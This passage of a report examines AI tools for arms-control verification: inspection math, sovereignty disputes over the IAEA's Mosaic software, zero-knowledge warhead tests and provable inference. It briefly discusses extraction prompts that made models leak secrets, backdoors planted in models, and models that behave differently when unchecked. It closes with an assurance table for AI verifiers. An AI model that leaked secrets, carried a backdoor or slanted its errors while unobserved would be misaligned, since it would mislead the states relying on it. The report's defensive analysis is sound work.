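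The large upgrades' failure depends on the assumed ceiling for the hiding score. That ceiling is 120, while the upgrades raise the detection score to only 82, so hiding eventually exceeds detection by a wide margin. If the ceiling were 80, the same equations would give about 0.39 undetected attempts with the usual upgrades and 0.22 with the large ones. Nobody can independently measure either the hiding or the detection score, so there is no empirical basis for preferring 120 to 80.

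The starting point is also optimistic. Allison and Herzog say they chose the steepness of the curve to match the IAEA's goal of about 90% detection, but with an index of −30, their formula gives almost exactly 100%. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that inspectors largely missed Iraq's programme before 1991.

Allison and Herzog's article contains some inconsistencies. An early version of the detection formula has a sign error that makes better hiding increase detection, although the published results fit the corrected version. They also say that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest cases, but their formula gives a reduction of only about 6%.

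The model also leaves out false alarms, which would use up inspectors' time and weaken the incentive to comply. A higher detection score counts as an improvement no matter how many lawful sites the new tools would flag. The argument about timing is more persuasive. If commercial technology improves every few months while an inspectorate takes years to approve a new tool, it is important to start early.

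### Using flags only as leads

Supporters of AI verification can accept most of this arithmetic and still argue that the tools are worth using to decide where people look next, but never to accuse a state. A flag that is right 8% of the time is too weak to support an accusation, but it is a very good lead, because a site chosen at random has only a 0.1% chance of being illicit. The system narrows 10,000 sites to 109, which include nine of the ten illicit ones.

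Inspectors could then use the cheapest checks first. Suppose new satellite images clear 90 of the 100 lawful sites and none of the illicit ones. Inspectors would then have to visit, or question the governments concerned about, only 19 sites, nearly half of them illicit. Most of the lawful sites would be cleared before anyone outside the inspectorate heard they had been flagged.

*Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) uses this approach in a proposed system for detecting nuclear weapons on satellites. Inspection spacecraft would direct a beam at each satellite and look for signs of nuclear fission. The designers accept a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, which they expect to produce at most about ten false alarms. An inspection spacecraft would then recheck each satellite that set off an alarm, from closer or with a stronger dose of radiation, to determine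 whether the alarm was false.

Quiet follow-up also makes deterrence easier, because it reduces C, the harm a false alarm does to an honest state. For the state with 100 sites and a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, inspectors had to detect 57% of cheating to deter it when C was 20 units. If quiet follow-up reduced C to one unit, they would need to detect only 27%.

Under the additional protocol, the IAEA can already ask to visit a location to resolve a question or inconsistency in a state's declaration. It must give its reasons in writing, so an AI tool would have to show inspectors what looked wrong, not just produce a score. The protocol also forbids the agency from checking declarations "mechanistically or systematically", which could rule out a policy of visiting every site the tool flags.

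A weakness of this approach is that inspectors working from a list of leads give less attention to sites that are not on it. In the example, one illicit site is among the roughly 9,890 that the system did not flag, and visiting 100 of these at random would have only about a 1% chance of finding it. Random visits would still help deter cheating, because no state could be sure that a clean result from the software would keep inspectors away.

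A lead can also become an accusation before anyone has checked it. The CIA's alert about the Kara Sea was secret, but officials protested to Moscow within days, and the story was in the newspapers 12 days after the tremor. People made that accusation, so a rule barring AI from making accusations would not have prevented it. It would help more to require that every alert include the probability that it is wrong, and that someone who has not seen the original conclusion check the evidence before a government acts.

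Above all, the approach requires an easy way to settle doubtful cases, and often there isn't one. No inspector could visit the area near China's test site after the tremors of June 2020, and the biological treaty has no inspectorate. If software flagged 100 lawful laboratories under that treaty, their governments could offer explanations or invite visitors, but nobody would have the authority to clear them.

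## Why do states object to AI verification on grounds of sovereignty?

States fear that AI verification will expose their secrets, treat them unequally, rely on a rival's technology, or lead to accusations based on evidence they cannot examine. Governments raised most of these objections to human inspectors long before AI, but AI weakens some of them and strengthens others.

States can consent to verification by treaty, so sovereignty does not rule it out. The dispute is usually about how far that consent goes. A government that has sent declarations to the OPCW since 1997 agreed to let officials read them, but it did not clearly agree to let software combine them with satellite images, job adverts and its scientists' publications. However, no state needs another's permission to study public records or take photographs from space, so a government cannot block AI analysis of these sources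 by withholding consent.

### When access reveals too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why states resist intrusive monitoring even when they have nothing illegal to hide. An inspection that confirms a base holds no banned weapons may also show an enemy how to attack it. An agreement therefore needs enough access to make cheating risky, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather break the agreement and exploit what it has learned. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions, and the states keep arming even though both would be better off with an agreement.

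Their model gives a condition for the first requirement. Leaving out a small discount for delay, a state will not cheat secretly if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in a given period, and k is the cost of the effort. G is how much better off the state would be with the weapon than after being punished. S is the extra value the deal creates, which the other side can offer as a reward and withdraw if it discovers cheating. The other side discovers cheating if the effort succeeds and the weapon becomes known, or if monitors detect an effort that has not yet succeeded, which they do with probability τ.

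Suppose G is 50, S is 10 and k is 1. If the effort has a 10% chance of success, monitors need a 33% chance of detecting it. If a more skilled state has a 15% chance of success, monitors need a 59% chance of detection, which usually requires giving them more access.

The table uses invented numbers to show how AI could help or hurt. Monitors need a 59% chance of detection, and the host will accept no more than 30 points on an imaginary scale that measures how much its military secrets are exposed.

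| Access | Without AI | AI that only improves detection | AI that also uncovers secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 30% detection, 10 exposure | 45%, 10 | 45%, 20 |
| Satellites and a few visits | 50%, 25 | 65%, 25 | 65%, 45 |
| Satellites and many visits | 70%, 50 | 80%, 50 | 80%, 80 |
| Access both sides would accept | None | A few visits | None |

AI eases the trade-off when states can use it to learn more about compliance from what is already visible. Satellites have eased it before. Coe and Vaynman argue that US-Soviet talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964 but similar talks later succeeded because, by then, satellites had made it possible to check the limits without inspectors. Software that counts bombers in radar images could similarly replace some inspectors' visits.

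A tool that reveals only what inspectors need to know can also make visits more acceptable. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept them at its own sites. The treaty it signed with the Soviet Union in 1987 gave inspectors less access. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

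AI worsens the trade-off when it draws more secrets from the same access. Daley makes this argument about monitoring the computers used to train AI, but it also applies to weapons sites. For example, a missile base might supply camera footage and vehicle records so that inspectors can count launchers, and AI might use them to work out how quickly the base's crews can prepare for war. The host also has to consider what future software could extract from stored data. If the host shares less as a result, the monitoring side has more doubts and asks for more access.

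To limit this problem, Daley proposes "filterability", meaning that the system would separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the host could check what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. Encryption and specially designed instruments might achieve part of this, but they could not stop a rival from combining the answer with its own intelligence.

False alarms can also prevent a deal. Coe and Vaynman assume there are none in their main model, but note that a higher false-alarm rate makes agreements harder to sustain, as it does in inspection games. A government could therefore have good reason to reject an AI verifier prone to false alarms, even if the verifier exposed no secrets.

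### Inspectors as possible spies

Iraq is the best-known case of a state fearing that inspectors would help its enemies. In the 1990s, the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein while UN inspectors searched for his weapons. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The office responsible for hiding Iraq's weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without learning about his security. Most of the visits that Iraq obstructed were to places that were sensitive in this way.

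US officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and avoided the 2003 war. This is hard to establish, because Washington had other reasons for distrust (Iraq had concealed most of its biological programme until a defection exposed it) and some US officials wanted to remove Saddam anyway.

A state may also want to hide weakness. Britain opposed inspections in the early 1930s partly because they would have revealed how small its military stocks were, which a minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had seen this, it might have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

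In 2001 the United States objected to the biological protocol on both sides of the trade-off, arguing that visits would miss cheats and expose secrets. Daley adds that disputes over export controls contributed to the protocol's failure. He cites *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) to explain that these disputes were harder to settle in biology because a building that inspectors would need to check for weapons work may also contain valuable commercial processes. An AI system that reduced the number of visits would answer part of the US objection, but states would still need evidence that it could catch cheats.

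Russia objected to New START inspections on two grounds. In August 2022 it said that Western restrictions on flights and visas kept its inspectors from reaching the United States, while American inspectors could still come to Russia. The United States replied that Russian inspectors could travel. In February 2023, two months after drones struck Engels, a base for nuclear-capable bombers, President Vladimir Putin objected that the United States wanted to inspect Russian bases while helping Ukraine to attack them.

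Fear of inspectors in wartime is reasonable, but Russia was also using arms control to put pressure on Washington over Ukraine. Remote monitoring with AI would remove the problem of flights and visas, but not necessarily the fear of attack, since an image that shows how many bombers are at a base also shows where they are parked.

Iran accused the IAEA of spying after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Its parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, and Iran International reports that the law requires the Supreme National Security Council to approve future inspections. A senior member of parliament claimed that Iran had found "suspicious espionage chips" in inspectors' shoes. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, called the accusation that the agency had passed information to Israel "lies", according to The Jerusalem Post. Iran has not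 publicly proved the charge, but the record of the Iraq inspections makes it harder for the agency to dismiss the fear that inspections can be used for spying.

### Why no state has demanded a challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for challenge inspections are meant to balance access and secrecy. The accused state has no right to refuse an inspection, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop one only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours of receiving the request. But the host can use "managed access", which lets it cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to rooms that the inspectors pick at random.

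States have several political reasons not to demand a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The accuser would have to present evidence, which might reveal how the accuser got it. The host can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive to let them inside, which may be long enough to remove evidence. If the inspectors then found nothing, the accused state could claim that the inspection had cleared it. It could also retaliate by demanding an inspection of its accuser.

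Britain had a strong reason to consider a challenge inspection in 2018, when it accused Russia of poisoning a former spy in Salisbury with a nerve agent. It asked the OPCW to analyse samples from Salisbury but did not demand an inspection in Russia. In the United States, a 1998 law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the Chemical Weapons Convention contains no such exception.

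The right to demand an inspection may deter some cheating even though no state has used it, because a state cannot be sure that others never will. But every year without a demand makes the first one look more hostile. Routine or randomly chosen visits would avoid this problem, since no state would have to accuse another.

AI could make it easier to justify a demand for an inspection. A government might use software to find suspicious construction in commercial images, which it could publish without exposing a spy. But it would still risk retaliation, and embarrassment if the inspectors found nothing. An AI flag that is probably false, like most of those in the earlier example of 10,000 sites, would be a poor reason to take those risks.

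### Equal rules and unequal capacity

In August 2026, India asked negotiators on the biological weapons treaty to add that any verification arrangement must apply in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner", CBW Events reports. India was not referring specifically to AI. Its position reflects its long-standing complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it has refused to join because the treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids all others to acquire them.

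The concern applies to AI because software can apply the same rule to every country and still treat them unequally. A classifier trained mostly on one country's missile sites will probably be best at finding that country's missiles. Searches of public records tend to examine open states most closely, which could worry rich democracies as much as poorer countries. Coe and Vaynman found that US officials in the Cold War thought their country's openness put it at a disadvantage against the Soviet Union.

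An inspectorate could respond by testing its software separately on different regions and types of state, and publishing the error rates. It could also report how often it flags each state and how many of those flags are false alarms. Large differences in false alarms would be better evidence of unfair treatment than differences in how often states are flagged, because states do not all behave in the same way.

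States also need the ability to check the results. Even with the test-ban network's raw data, a government without seismologists has to rely on someone else's interpretation. AI could increase this reliance, because a state that cannot afford data scientists or computing power may have a legal right to challenge a result but no practical way to do so.

Training and shared computing would help, but states disagree about paying for them. In the August talks on a fund for biological cooperation, India noted that delegates had replaced compulsory contributions with voluntary ones to win agreement. The United States objected to accepting money from donors that are not treaty members, such as the European Union. The Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute on its own if the EU could not. A programme to build AI capacity would face the same questions, although these talks were not about AI.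 Countries would also remain dependent on a donor that gave them a finished tool and taught them only how to use it.

### Foreign software and the Mosaic dispute

Whoever builds an AI verifier chooses its training examples, which determine much of what the system classifies as normal. A foreign supplier could also stop updating the software or come under pressure from its own government. Running the system offline does not remove the supplier's influence over its design.

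Diplomats had these concerns about the IAEA years before the 2025 war. Bloomberg's *Peter Thiel in Eye of Iran Storm as Deadline Looms for Trump* (2018) reported that the agency was using software from Palantir, an American data company that began with CIA funding. Some diplomats and officials were uneasy about the close ties between Palantir's co-founder, Peter Thiel, and Donald Trump. Russia's envoy said the IAEA's growing powers were justified only if its system remained objective and "depoliticized". A group of non-aligned countries, including Brazil and India, said the agency's "integrity and credibility" were at stake.

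The dispute centres on the IAEA's Modernization of Safeguards Information Technology project (Mosaic). In its announcement, the IAEA (2018) says that 150 in-house staff developed more than 20 applications for planning, reporting and analysis over three years, at a cost of €41 million. The announcement does not mention Palantir. *The Modernization of Safeguards Information Technology (MOSAIC)* (Abazi and Coyne, 2018) also describes custom-built applications that replaced a 20-year-old mainframe. Mosaic is therefore a collection of systems, many of which do ordinary office work.

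Some of the IAEA's software used machine learning. *Data Fusion at Scale* (Claude, Coyne and Calle, 2017) describes a Collaborative Analysis Platform that combines data from all the relevant safeguards systems. In *Detection of undeclared nuclear material and activities using the Collaborative Analysis Platform*, other IAEA staff (Iancu, Wilson and colleagues) explain that analysts use it to compare hundreds of millions of items with states' declarations. Neither abstract names a supplier. Bloomberg, citing IAEA documents, reported that Palantir's tool was at Mosaic's "analytical core" and helped the agency plan and justify unscheduled inspections. There had been 60 of these in Iran since 2016.

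Claims made in 2025 went much further. *The IAEA's MOSAIC Weapon* (Klarenberg, 2025) called Mosaic a Palantir creation deeply embedded in the agency's inspections. An article published by the Ron Paul Institute said that the board's resolution against Iran on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel attacked, reportedly drew on Mosaic's output. *Palantir, Seemingly Everywhere All at Once* (2025), from the UN-focused news site PassBlue, said the IAEA had hired Palantir for the whole $50 million project, which is hard to reconcile with the agency's account of work by its own staff.

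Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2026) added that Mosaic had flagged an apparent surge of enriched uranium between 6 and 12 June, which reportedly formed the basis of Israel's intelligence. Such a flag could not have influenced the IAEA's report to its board, because the agency had completed the report on 31 May.

The report also relied on uranium particles from three undeclared sites, which UN Geneva's *Monitoring Iran and promoting peaceful use of nuclear energy* (2025) names as Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad. Israel's prime minister had publicly identified Turquzabad in 2018, before inspectors took samples there. The influence of foreign intelligence on that part of the investigation is therefore better documented than that of AI.

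Grossi denied that Mosaic replaced inspections, according to Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025), a machine-written summary of a press conference. This is not a denial that the agency used Palantir's software. UNifeed's *UN / IAEA Grossi Presser* (2025), the UN's record of the event, quotes him denying that an IAEA report led to the war. He said the report contained "nothing fundamentally different" from earlier ones.

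Public evidence supports the claim that software, probably including Palantir's, helped the IAEA analyse information and choose where to look, but not the allegation that an algorithm produced the finding against Iran. The agency could have made that allegation easier to refute by publishing which supplier's software it used, for which tasks, and what happened to the resulting leads.

States might trust the software more if they helped to build it. Daley suggests joint testing of AI, in much shorter rounds than the two decades of expert work behind the test-ban treaty. Testers would agree in advance on the kinds of cheating to simulate, disclose their funding and let others repeat the results. Governments could then look for biases before the software examined their sites. But a potential cheat could also learn what the software misses, so some tests would have to stay secret, and states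 would have to trust the people who ran them.

### The right to see and contest evidence

A state cannot properly defend itself against an accusation without knowing the evidence. AI makes this defence harder when a model produces a score that even its operators cannot explain. In Bloomberg's article, the verification expert Andreas Persbo warned that analysts who feed a false assumption into such a system can end up "convincing yourself that shadows are real". The accused state may be the only one able to identify the false assumption.

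Three days after the IAEA's 2025 report, Iran sent a detailed objection, which the agency circulated to all its members as IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Ynet's *Iran denies IAEA claims of undeclared nuclear activity, blames Israel for ‘sabotage’* reports that Iran blamed "fabricated Israeli intelligence" and said someone had planted the suspicious traces. The IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation* says that very little of the information the agency uses comes from third parties, and that the agency checks this material and raises questions with the state concerned. Iran could dispute the uranium findings, but it had no comparable way to examine any software that had helped analysts decide what to investigate.

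The sovereignty objection is weaker if the software only suggests where to look and inspectors then collect independent evidence. Uranium particles are equally good evidence whether the lead came from an algorithm, a spy or a newspaper. But the search can still be unfair if the software repeatedly sends inspectors to one country and overlooks similar signs in another.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, when inspectors take a sample, the host state has the right to keep part of it or take a duplicate, so its own laboratory can repeat the analysis. An inspectorate that uses AI could similarly give a state the images and records that led the model to flag a site, along with the model's name and version. The state could then point out, for example, that a supposed missile shelter was a grain store, or ask for a second analysis by a different model.

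Full disclosure would expose some intelligence sources, and a state with unlimited access to the model could keep adjusting its camouflage until the software no longer detected it. Daley suggests that a panel trusted by both sides could examine sensitive methods and publish its conclusions and the remaining uncertainty. A government could reasonably accept this arrangement when the evidence is used to request a site visit. It would have much stronger grounds to refuse if other states wanted to find it in breach of a treaty on evidence that only the panel had seen.

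## Can an AI inspector examine secrets without leaking them?

This is partly possible. Physicists have compared simple test objects without revealing their contents, and computer scientists can now prove which AI model produced an answer. Such methods could let a state show that a warhead is real, or let an AI model check the state's confidential records, without revealing secrets to a rival. But they work only on what the host supplies, and cannot show that it is genuine or complete.

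### What hosts can already hide

Inspectors already accept limits on what they see, as when they counted covered re-entry vehicles under New START. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on managed access let the host of a challenge inspection remove sensitive papers and restrict sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists. The instrument used for the analysis measures everything in the sample, including a company's secret ingredients, but its software can report only the listed chemicals. The IAEA's additional protocol also allows managed access, as long as inspectors can still check for undeclared nuclear material.

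If inspectors bring cameras and AI, physically covering a sensitive object protects the host better than a promise that the software will ignore it, because someone could analyse the recording again later.

Covers do not help when inspectors need to measure the secret itself. To confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead, they would have to measure its radiation, which could also reveal the warhead's shape, materials and mass.

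### Information barriers

An information barrier is equipment that measures a secret object but reveals only an agreed answer. A detector and a computer sit inside a closed box, and the inspector sees a green or red light.

The computer can check an attribute, an agreed property such as containing more than 2 kg of plutonium. This works for any warhead design that has the property, but a 3 kg lump of plutonium that was never part of a weapon would also pass. The computer can instead compare the object's radiation with a template, which is a measurement of the radiation from a reference warhead. The lump would fail this test, but each design needs its own template, and the inspector has to trust that the reference warhead is genuine.

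Both sides also have to trust the box. The host worries that it secretly stores the measurements, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show green. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, warn that electronic barriers can be tampered with in both ways. British, American and Russian national laboratories have worked on barriers, but experts still disagree about how to build one, according to Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm*.

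### Comparing warheads without measuring them

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a template test that never records the secret. They based it on the zero-knowledge proof, a procedure that shows a statement is true while revealing nothing else.

Lyu and colleagues explain the idea with a tunnel that splits into two branches, joined at the far end by a locked door. A woman who says she knows the door's password walks down one branch, out of sight. A man then comes to the fork and calls out which branch she must return by. If she does not know the password, she has a 50% chance of already being in that branch, and a 1 in 65,536 chance of bluffing successfully 16 times in a row. The man becomes convinced that she knows the password but never learns it.

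The warhead test sends a beam of neutrons through the object to a row of detectors behind it. Each detector contains tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them. Suppose a detector would collect 1,000 bubbles with nothing in front of it, but a true warhead lets through only enough neutrons to make 300. Before the inspection, the host secretly exposes that detector to neutrons until it holds 700 bubbles. The host prepares the other detectors in the same way.

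| Detector | Secret preload | Added by a true warhead | Total | Added by a fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 |
| B | 550 | 450 | 1,000 | 600 | 1,150 |
| C | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 450 | 850 |

The inspector sees only the totals. A true warhead gives a uniform count of 1,000, the same as an empty beam, so the inspector learns nothing about its design. A fake produces a pattern in the counts. Measured counts also vary randomly, typically by about 32 when the average is 1,000, so a difference of 150 would be hard to mistake for chance.

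The preloads have to vary randomly too. If the host put exactly 700 bubbles in detector A every time, all the variation in the total would come from the warhead's 300. The total would typically vary by only about 17, and an inspector who saw enough results could work out the 300 from that variation.

A dishonest host could prepare preloads to match its fakes. To counter this, the inspector decides at random which set of detectors goes with which object. Suppose nine of ten objects are fakes and the tenth is a genuine reference warhead. The host prepares nine sets for the fakes and one for the reference, but the set meant for the reference has a one-in-ten chance of going to it. If the test also overlooks 10% of mismatches, the host has a 19% chance of escaping detection. Repeating the whole test with new preloads would reduce this to about 4%.

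A mismatch also reveals something about the objects, so a host risks exposing its own secrets if it cheats, but also if it is honest and prepares its detectors badly.

Philippe and colleagues tested the method on arrangements of aluminium and steel cubes hidden under a hood. They used seven detectors and added up the results of ten exposures of about four minutes each. One object was identical to the reference and four had altered arrangements. They found that the method could confirm an identical object without revealing its layout, and could detect objects that differed significantly.

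This experiment showed that the principle works, but the cubes contained no uranium or plutonium, and the researchers used only one viewing angle and one neutron energy. A real inspection would need several angles and energies, because a fake might look right from one angle.

In 2018 physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested a different method, which uses gamma rays to identify particular isotopes in an object. A foil of secret composition disguises how much of each isotope the object contains. This method also distinguished stand-ins for real warheads from fakes. No public test of either method appears to have used an actual warhead.

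### An AI judge with no reference warhead

Lyu and colleagues at the China Institute of Atomic Energy propose a neural network that removes the need for a reference warhead. A source sends low-energy neutrons into the object, where they split uranium-235 atoms and release faster neutrons. These pass through a plastic wall with 400 holes, 60% of which the host has filled with plastic rods in a secret random pattern. The wall scrambles the image so that the detectors behind it no longer show the warhead's round shape. The network then estimates from the scrambled counts whether the object contains enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon.

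The researchers trained the network on simulated objects. The fakes included one with uranium enriched to 49% instead of about 96%, and another missing 4 kg of its 12 kg of enriched uranium. They report that the network could tell real objects from fakes but give no accuracy figure.

The network also accepted loose pieces of uranium that matched a warhead's in mass and enrichment. Lyu and colleagues present this as evidence that the network ignores the weapon's design. But it also means the network performs an attribute test, so a state could present uranium from a storeroom and claim credit for dismantling a warhead.

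The method may not protect every secret either. The inspector receives the scrambled counts, which fall noticeably when uranium is missing, and might use them to estimate how much uranium a real warhead contains. The paper does not prove this is impossible.

### Proving which model ran

An AI verifier might also need to read confidential documents. Suppose Karsia, the fictional country with the unexplained fermenters, says the fermenters make animal vaccine but refuses to show its rivals the company's production records. Karsia could run an agreed AI model on the records and publish only its answer on whether the records explain the fermenters. Other governments would then need evidence that Karsia had run the model rather than written the answer itself.

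Secure hardware provides such evidence with the least overhead. Some processors and AI chips can run a program in a protected area that the computer's owner cannot see into or alter. The chip calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and signs it with a secret key. It also signs a fresh random number from the inspector, so Karsia cannot reuse an old signature. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes this as a practical way to show that nobody has tampered with the code. The protection slows AI models by less than 7%, according to benchmarks cited in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026).

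But everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer. That would be hard for Russia or China if the chips came from American companies such as Intel and Nvidia. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of using chips this way. The machine would also be in Karsia's own building, where Karsia could tamper with it. In 2025 university researchers extracted signing keys from Intel's protected processors by attaching a device built for less than $1,000 to the computer's memory. With such a key, a host could forge the signature.

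A cryptographic proof relies on mathematics, so nobody has to trust the host's chips. The host publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Without revealing the weights, the commitment stops the host from swapping the model later. Software then expresses every step of the model's calculation as equations and produces a proof that they all hold. The inspector can check the proof much more quickly than the host can create it.

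These proofs used to be very slow. The zkLLM system, published in 2024, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. *DiFR* (2025) reports an estimate that proving a reply of 2,000 tokens, or pieces of text, would take about 18 days if each token needed a separate proof. But a host can wait until the reply is finished and prove all the tokens together. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that does this on a single graphics chip. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces another, called FlashProve.

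| System | Model's parameters | Proving time | Hides the model's weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 803 seconds for one pass | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, about 16 billion of them used for each token | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, averaged over a batch | Yes |

Proving an answer still takes far more computing than producing it. Solberg reports that it takes 41 to 50 times as much for Sable, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports 70 to 95 times as much for FlashProve. Across published systems, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) finds that a proof takes between 0.02 and 0.9 seconds per token. This would be expensive for a popular chatbot but not for an inspectorate, since a 4,096-token proof from Sable costs about 6 cents.

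The proofs cover a modified model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary AI calculations can give slightly different results on different machines. In one test, Sable's version of a model picked the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Governments would therefore need to test the modified version before agreeing to use it.

They would also need to check what a proof covers. Solberg points out that FlashProve normally checks only one token of a reply, and that a reply cut short still passes the check as a shorter reply. If the model wrote that the records explained one fermenter but not the other, Karsia might be able to publish only the part about the fermenter that was explained.

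Neither system is ready for Karsia's records. Sable reveals parts of the calculation to whoever checks the proof. FlashProve hides the model from a customer who already knows the question, but Karsia would want to use a public model and hide its records. Zero-knowledge proofs can in principle hide inputs such as these records, but someone would have to build and test a version that does so.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a much faster alternative that takes milliseconds because it checks only a sample of the model's internal calculations. But the method relies on statistical assumptions, and the sample it discloses might reveal something about a secret input.

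### A model that reads both sides' secrets

These proofs work best when one state holds all the secrets, because that state can run the model itself. Suppose instead that a neighbouring country has a secret report from an informant in Karsia's vaccine company. Neither government will show the other its documents, but someone needs to compare them.

Cryptographers can calculate a result from several parties' encrypted data without revealing any of it, but doing this with a language model is extremely slow. One system that Duddu and He cite needs about five minutes per token, so a 200-token answer would take almost 17 hours.

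*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using an AI model as a trusted intermediary. Karsia and its neighbour would agree on the model, the question and the permitted answers, such as "explained" or "not explained". The model would read both sets of documents in a sealed environment, output one of those answers and keep nothing. The paper describes a similar audit, in which a model examines a company's systems and the regulator learns only whether they store personal data unsafely.

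To make sure the model keeps nothing, its operators could run it on a dedicated chip that loses its memory when switched off. Inspectors could X-ray the chip, compare it with the blueprints and place it in an enclosure that blocks radio signals. This is only a thought experiment, but such a machine might be easier to check than an ordinary data centre.

The result would still depend on the model's judgment. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography, because nobody can precisely define a correct answer to many questions in ordinary language. They also gave Gemini 1.5 Flash 1,000 small logic puzzles that involved checking whether linked points on a diagram had different colours, and it was right only 35% of the time. That model is now far out of date, but the test illustrates why ordinary software should handle questions with exact rules.

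Duddu and He built what they describe as the first working system of this kind. They ran models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on secure hardware and asked them questions about texts in which certain words were secret. When the researchers used questions designed to extract those words, the unprotected models revealed them in 49% to 100% of answers. The researchers then trained the models to resist such questions and added another model to check and rewrite their answers. This reduced the rate to between 0% and 4%.

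The protection also made the models slightly worse at general questions and added about nine seconds to each answer, or almost 40 if the answer needed rewriting. Even a 4% leak rate would be too high for a warhead design. But these models could write freely, and a model limited to a few fixed answers would reveal much less.

Even if the inspector can give only fixed answers, such as yes or no, a series of them can reveal a secret. Twenty yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one possibility among a million. A rival that could keep asking whether a base had more than 100 missiles, then more than 50, and so on, would soon learn the exact number. Governments would therefore have to agree on the questions, and how many each side could ask, before giving the model any documents. They would also have to trust the model, because proof that the agreed model ran would not rule out a backdoor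 planted in it.

### Genuine and complete data

If Karsia removed 200 pages from its production records, the agreed model could still run correctly on the rest, and the proof would be valid. The system that Duddu and He built signs a hash of every input, so others would notice if Karsia changed a document later, but they could not tell from the hash whether the document was forged to begin with.

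The warhead test has the same weakness. If the reference warhead is a fake, identical fakes will match it. Philippe and colleagues suggest taking the reference warhead from an in-service missile or bomber that the inspectors choose. This is sensible because a state is unlikely to arm its own forces with dummies. However, inspectors would have to keep track of the warhead until the test.

Sealed cameras and sensors that sign their data as they record it would make the data harder to forge later, but they could not detect a staged scene, such as an inflatable missile in a silo.

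Inspectors can also compare records with real objects. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents a prototype for tracking warheads in which states commit to their records without disclosing sensitive details. Suppose inspectors could choose entries for the host to reveal and then check them against the warheads. If 5% of the entries were false, inspectors who checked 20 at random would have a 64% chance of finding at least one false entry.

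However, checking entries cannot reveal a warhead the state left off the list. To find one, inspectors would have to choose a bunker and check whether everything in it appears in the records. In their study of AI agreements, Baker and colleagues similarly treat checking declared activity and ruling out undeclared activity as separate tasks. Their suggestions for the second task include whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence, which could also help inspectors find a bunker they do not know about.

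## Does an AI verifier need its own alignment guarantees?

The guarantees an AI verifier needs depend on how much authority it has. A tool that copies figures from a declaration needs only accuracy tests, because an expert can check its output against the original. An agent that chooses what inspectors see also needs evidence that its errors do not favour a particular state. Nobody can yet provide strong evidence of this for a large model.

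Alignment is the degree to which an AI system reliably pursues its intended goals. It differs from accuracy because a system that is right 99.9% of the time could still be badly aligned if its few errors all served the same purpose.

### Levels of authority

The table runs from least to most authority. The assurances are cumulative, so a system that recommends findings also needs all those in the two rows above it.

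| What the AI does | Harm from an unnoticed fault | Assurance it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Extracts data, such as the quantity of a chemical in a scanned declaration | A wrong figure enters the records | Tests on documents with known answers, and an expert who compares each record with the original |
| Ranks leads, such as satellite images or scientific papers | Analysts never see the item that matters | Regular samples of what the system rejected, and checks that its misses do not cluster on one state or subject |
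| Recommends a finding about a state | Officials with no time to repeat the analysis accept a wrong conclusion | Sources for each claim, a separate analysis, and evidence about hidden tampering and about how the model behaves when nobody is checking |
| Decides whether a state has complied | The system wrongly accuses or clears a state | Strong evidence about its goals, and governments' agreement to give up the decision |
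| Acts on its decision, for example by triggering sanctions | The harm occurs before anyone can correct it | Strict limits on what the system can reach, and a tested way to stop it and reverse its actions |

The IAEA does not allow AI to recommend a conclusion about a state, which keeps the agency's tools in the first two rows. The chatbot that the OPCW's working group proposes could come close to the third row, because it would draft reports. A statement in a draft that a declaration contains no inconsistencies is in practice a recommended finding.

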